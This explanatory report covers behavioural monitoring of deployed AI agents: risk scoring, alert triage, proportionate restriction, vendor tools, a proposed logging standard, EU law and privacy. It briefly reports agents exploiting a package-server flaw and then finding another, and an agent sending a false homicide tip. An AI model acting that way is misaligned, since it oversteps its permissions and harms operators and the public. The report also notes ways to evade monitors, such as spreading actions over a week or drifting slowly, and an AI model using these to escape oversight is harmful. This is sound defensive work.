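Suppose the support agent triggers a signature for messages that contain customer numbers. The signature has a score of 0.9 but fires 90 times a day, so its weight is only 0.09. The agent also departs from its baseline for records read. That signal has a score of 0.6 and occurs once a day, so its weight is 0.55. Together they raise the risk from 0 to 0.59, below the study's alert threshold of 0.7. If the agent then writes to an address it has never used, a signal with a weight of 0.5, the risk reaches 0.79. The analyst then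 receives one alert that lists all three reasons, instead of three separate alerts.

Operators should check two weaknesses in this method. The formula treats the signals as independent, but a new family plan could increase both the reads and the number of new addresses. The risk also halves every six hours, so a value of 0.59 falls to 0.04 after a day. An agent that spreads its actions over a week might never reach the threshold.

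Another option is to use the methods in sequence. Anthropic first searched 481 million transcripts for simple patterns such as public web addresses, a task suited to signatures. That left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to read. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A first stage that took little compute was essential at that scale, since even one false alarm per million transcripts would have produced 481 false alarms. But the first stage limits what the second can find, because Claude never read the 98% of transcripts without a matching pattern.

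Failures can improve both signatures and baselines. An investigator who has traced a confirmed leak can write a signature for the way it happened, remove the affected days from the baseline and check whether any recorded feature changed before the leak. If none did, the operator needs a new feature or tighter permissions. After the false tip, Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

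## What happens after an alert

After the false homicide tip, Anthropic could switch off live internet access in its internal evaluations because no customer depended on them. A company whose agent answers 500 tickets a day can't stop it after every alert. Someone has to find out what changed and choose a response proportionate to the danger.

### Following one alert

Suppose the monitor reports one morning in June that the support agent read 6.0 records per ticket the day before, 10 standard deviations above its spring baseline.

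The analyst first checks the list of recorded updates for a release on the day of the jump, such as a database change. A match is stronger evidence that a release caused the jump if the company releases rarely, because a coincidence is then less likely. Suppose the company releases on one day in five. If a release caused the jump, it will be on the list, but a jump with another cause has only a 20% chance of falling on a release day. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a release is responsible by $1/0.2 = 5$. If the company releases every day, a match adds no evidence. If there is no match, the model's provider may still have made an unannounced update. A match also doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can get in through a release.

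The analyst then looks at the features named in the alert. Nearly all of the score comes from the number of records read. Over 500 tickets, the rise from 3.0 to 6.0 reads per ticket amounts to 1,500 extra reads. There could be three extra reads on every ticket, which suggests a change to the whole system, or 150 on each of ten tickets, which suggests something unusual about those ten. The traces show whose records were read.

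The analyst then replays the company's fixed test tickets through a copy of the agent that cannot contact anyone. If the copy also reads six records per ticket, the change is in the model or the harness, because the tickets are the same as in spring. If it reads three, the cause is probably in the live tickets or in something the copy lacks, such as the agent's memory. A normal replay doesn't show that the agent is safe, since a malicious instruction may appear only in live tickets.

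The size of the deviation is a poor guide to harm. The 1,500 extra reads may be harmless if the data stayed inside the company, but even one record sent to a stranger is a leak. The analyst therefore checks the agent's outgoing messages, looks for new recipients and works out whether anything harmful is still happening.

If the database release fully explains the alert, the analyst can dismiss it, write down the reason and start a new baseline. If the cause is still unclear, the company can restrict the agent to the records of customers named in the ticket. If the replay points to a new version, the company can roll back to the old one. This also tests the explanation, because reads should return to three per ticket if it is right. A rollback can't recall messages the agent has already sent, however. If records are leaving the company, the company should stop the agent at once and investigate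 afterwards.

### Matching the response to the agent

The right response depends on what the agent is able to do as well as on how convincing the alert is. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $L$ the loss that a restriction would prevent, and $c$ the cost of keeping the restriction in place during the investigation. Restricting the agent is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a restriction costs $300 in slower service. If the agent only drafts replies for a person to send, the loss might be $500, and the restriction makes sense only if the alert is more than 60% likely to be real. If the agent can read every customer's record and send e-mail, the loss might be $200,000, and a chance of 0.15% is enough. An operator should therefore expect to restrict powerful agents in response to alerts that usually turn out to be false. A reasonable scale might look like this:

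| What the agent can do | First response to a serious alert | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text that a person checks | Investigate during working hours | The team that runs it |
| Read customers' records | Limit it to customers named in the ticket | The team that runs it, after a replay |
| Send messages or pay refunds | Hold each action for a person's approval | Two people, one from outside the team |
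| Change production systems or direct other agents | Revoke its credentials | Two people, once someone has explained the cause in writing |

An agent can do more harm while an alert waits for a person. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 600 heads of security by the vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. In that time, the support agent would handle about 310 tickets and read more than 900 extra records.

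Automatic responses have to be narrow, though. A monitor that flags only 3.8% of normal sessions, as the Claude version of AlignmentCheck did on AgentDojo, would raise 19 false alerts a day on 500 tickets. Holding those 19 tickets for a person to check is manageable, but shutting down the whole agent that often would be impractical. It would also let a malicious customer disable the agent by sending strange tickets.

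Restoring an agent needs more care than restricting it, because the team that depends on the agent wants it back quickly. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that several people authorise each restoration. The agent should have no permission to lift its own restrictions. Those who restore it should also know that the cause is gone. OpenAI repaired the flaw that its agents had exploited on the package server, but the agents later found another.

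### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, checks agents built with Google's development kit. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical models and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions, a second layer assesses whether those sessions are a threat, and a third examines individual tool calls. The threats include misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role. The service reads logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't block the actions it checks.

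Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an agent that looks up stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Each of the system's findings comes with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. These would help with triage, although a fluent explanation can still be wrong. Google also plans to let users write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, which would help them estimate how many false alerts to expect.

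Amazon's guidance describes a system that customers assemble from its cloud services. They choose which features to track for each agent, and the software learns a normal range. For a customer-support agent, Amazon suggests tracking the volume of outgoing e-mail and the number of retrievals across customers. Tracking these might well have caught the extra reads in June. The range adapts to normal variation, so it may also adapt to slow drift, as moving baselines do.

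When a deviation passes a severity threshold, the system responds automatically in a fixed order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations.
2. Block the agent's credentials with a rule that denies every request, but keep the identity for investigators.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe alternative.

The snapshot comes first because quarantine can destroy evidence. Blocking the credentials matters because someone could restart a stopped agent with the same permissions. AWS recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter.

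Microsoft's Defender monitors agents built with several Microsoft tools, as well as some coding agents on employees' computers. Scalzi (2026), of the security firm Compass Security, explains how to set it up in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Defender inspects each tool call before the agent makes it and can block suspicious ones. The default rule only records what it finds, and Scalzi suggests adding one that blocks. Protection for coding agents was still being tested in November 2026, and Scalzi advises trying it on a few devices first. Blocking suspicious calls, such as attempted prompt injections, seems closer to matching signatures than to comparing an agent with its own past behaviour.

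None of these documents helps a buyer estimate accuracy. Google's overview and AWS's guidance include no recall or false positive rate, and Scalzi covers Defender's settings but not its error rates. An operator can get a rough estimate by running a product with blocking turned off and checking what it flags. If it flags none of 1,000 independent normal sessions, the false positive rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Measuring recall requires planting known changes as well.

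### A proposed common format

Each of these products works with particular kinds of agent. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for exchanging behavioural records between systems. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual, and the task force has not adopted it. The August 2026 version expires on 27 February 2027. The draft contains a worked example but no test results.

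Under the draft, the software that runs an agent records each action as an event, with a time, a sequence number and a digital signature. Each event also contains a hash, a short code computed from the agent's previous event. If someone deletes or alters an event, the hash in the next one no longer matches. The hashes can therefore reveal tampering with recorded events, but not actions that the software never recorded.

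Updates are signed events too. A sudden shift in behaviour without a recorded update raises a deviation signal, which automates the analyst's first check. A provider's silent update would also raise this signal, because the operator wouldn't have known to record it.

The draft requires two baselines, one covering the latest 24 hours and one covering 90 days. A large difference between them warns that someone may be shifting the baseline gradually. If the support agent drifted by 0.1 standard deviations a day and the estimate of the normal spread stayed fixed, the gap to a plain 90-day average would pass 3 standard deviations on about day 38. A drift slower than about 0.066 standard deviations a day would never reach that gap, so it could still double the agent's reads in just over five months.

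An agent can also be compared with a peer group of agents that share its purpose. A recognised authority signs the list of members, so that an agent can't simply claim to belong to a more permissive group. Operators can exchange signed baselines too, which would let an agent take its history to a new host. This seems less useful than it sounds, because a baseline recorded in one harness may not describe the same model in another.

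Each event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1, based on the rate of events, their mix, the choice of tool and the comparison with peers. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so the scale can't distinguish an event slightly beyond that from one far beyond it. Each operator also chooses its own weights for these factors, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things on different monitors.

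Once someone has confirmed that an agent is misbehaving, a shared registry would publish a signed revocation covering that agent and any agents it had created. Sharif acknowledges that the format cannot expose an agent that has always behaved maliciously within its baseline.

### Security teams are still defining normal

A survey published on 5 November 2026 suggests that many companies lack a usable baseline. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products, asked security professionals about their organisations. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing them. About half maintained any baselines for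 agents, compared with 76% for employees' sign-ins. Asked about the next two years of spending on behavioural monitoring, 43% said they would invest most in AI agents, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

These are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and the sponsor benefits if companies feel unprepared. The answers also seem inconsistent. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, a category that includes agents, than by people, yet baseline coverage was much lower for agents.

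One security chief in the report described the problem of AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job has no past behaviour of its own, so its baseline would have to come from earlier agents that did similar work.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The other serious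 incidents are serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
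| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Articles 72 and 73 will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 55, however, already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

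A deviation that causes no harm does not by itself have to be reported as a serious incident, but it can trigger other duties once the high-risk rules apply. The provider would have to consider it as part of its monitoring. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authority, and suspend its use, if the investigation gives the company reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

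The support agent is probably not high-risk, since answering questions about parcels is not a listed use. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies to it. If the extra reads exposed customers' data to someone not authorised to see it, the company may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

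### The cost in analysts' time and privacy

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace with their alerts. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If a team adds a monitor for agents, its analysts may therefore ignore other alerts.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security vendor Intezer sorted about 73,000 alerts that AI tools had triggered across many companies. Intezer classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. If dismissing an alert takes five minutes, dismissing the noise would take about 5,700 hours, or nearly 400 hours per real attack. That falls to about 80 minutes per useful alert if the useful alerts also include genuine risks, such as a coding agent that someone is running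 with its safeguards turned off.

Intezer's figures mostly reflect security rules designed to catch intruders, so they don't measure baselines for agents. Coding agents routinely open network connections and read stored passwords as part of legitimate work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes the same problem in data from its customers' computers. Separate baselines for agents might remove some of this noise, but neither analysis tested that. AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of the total but grew almost eightfold between February and June 2026.

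Monitoring also puts privacy at risk. Google's service requires customers to log what users type and what the agent replies. Defender can collect parts of prompts as evidence. Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information, but Scalzi does not seem fully convinced. The support agent's logs would contain names, addresses and complaints, and anyone who broke into the monitoring system could read them.

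The company can count records per ticket without the text of conversations. To check whether each record belongs to a customer named in the ticket, it can replace customer numbers with codes computed using a secret key. The same number still produces the same code, but someone without the key can't recover the numbers by trying every possibility. Judging whether a message was harmful does require the text, so the company could keep full conversations for a few weeks and the counts for longer.

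Sharif's draft recommends similar codes, along with encryption and limits on how long operators keep data. It also acknowledges that erasing a customer's data for privacy can break its chain of signed events. An operator could reduce this conflict by storing conversations separately and putting only a keyed code for each one in the signed event. It could then delete the conversation and its key without breaking the chain.
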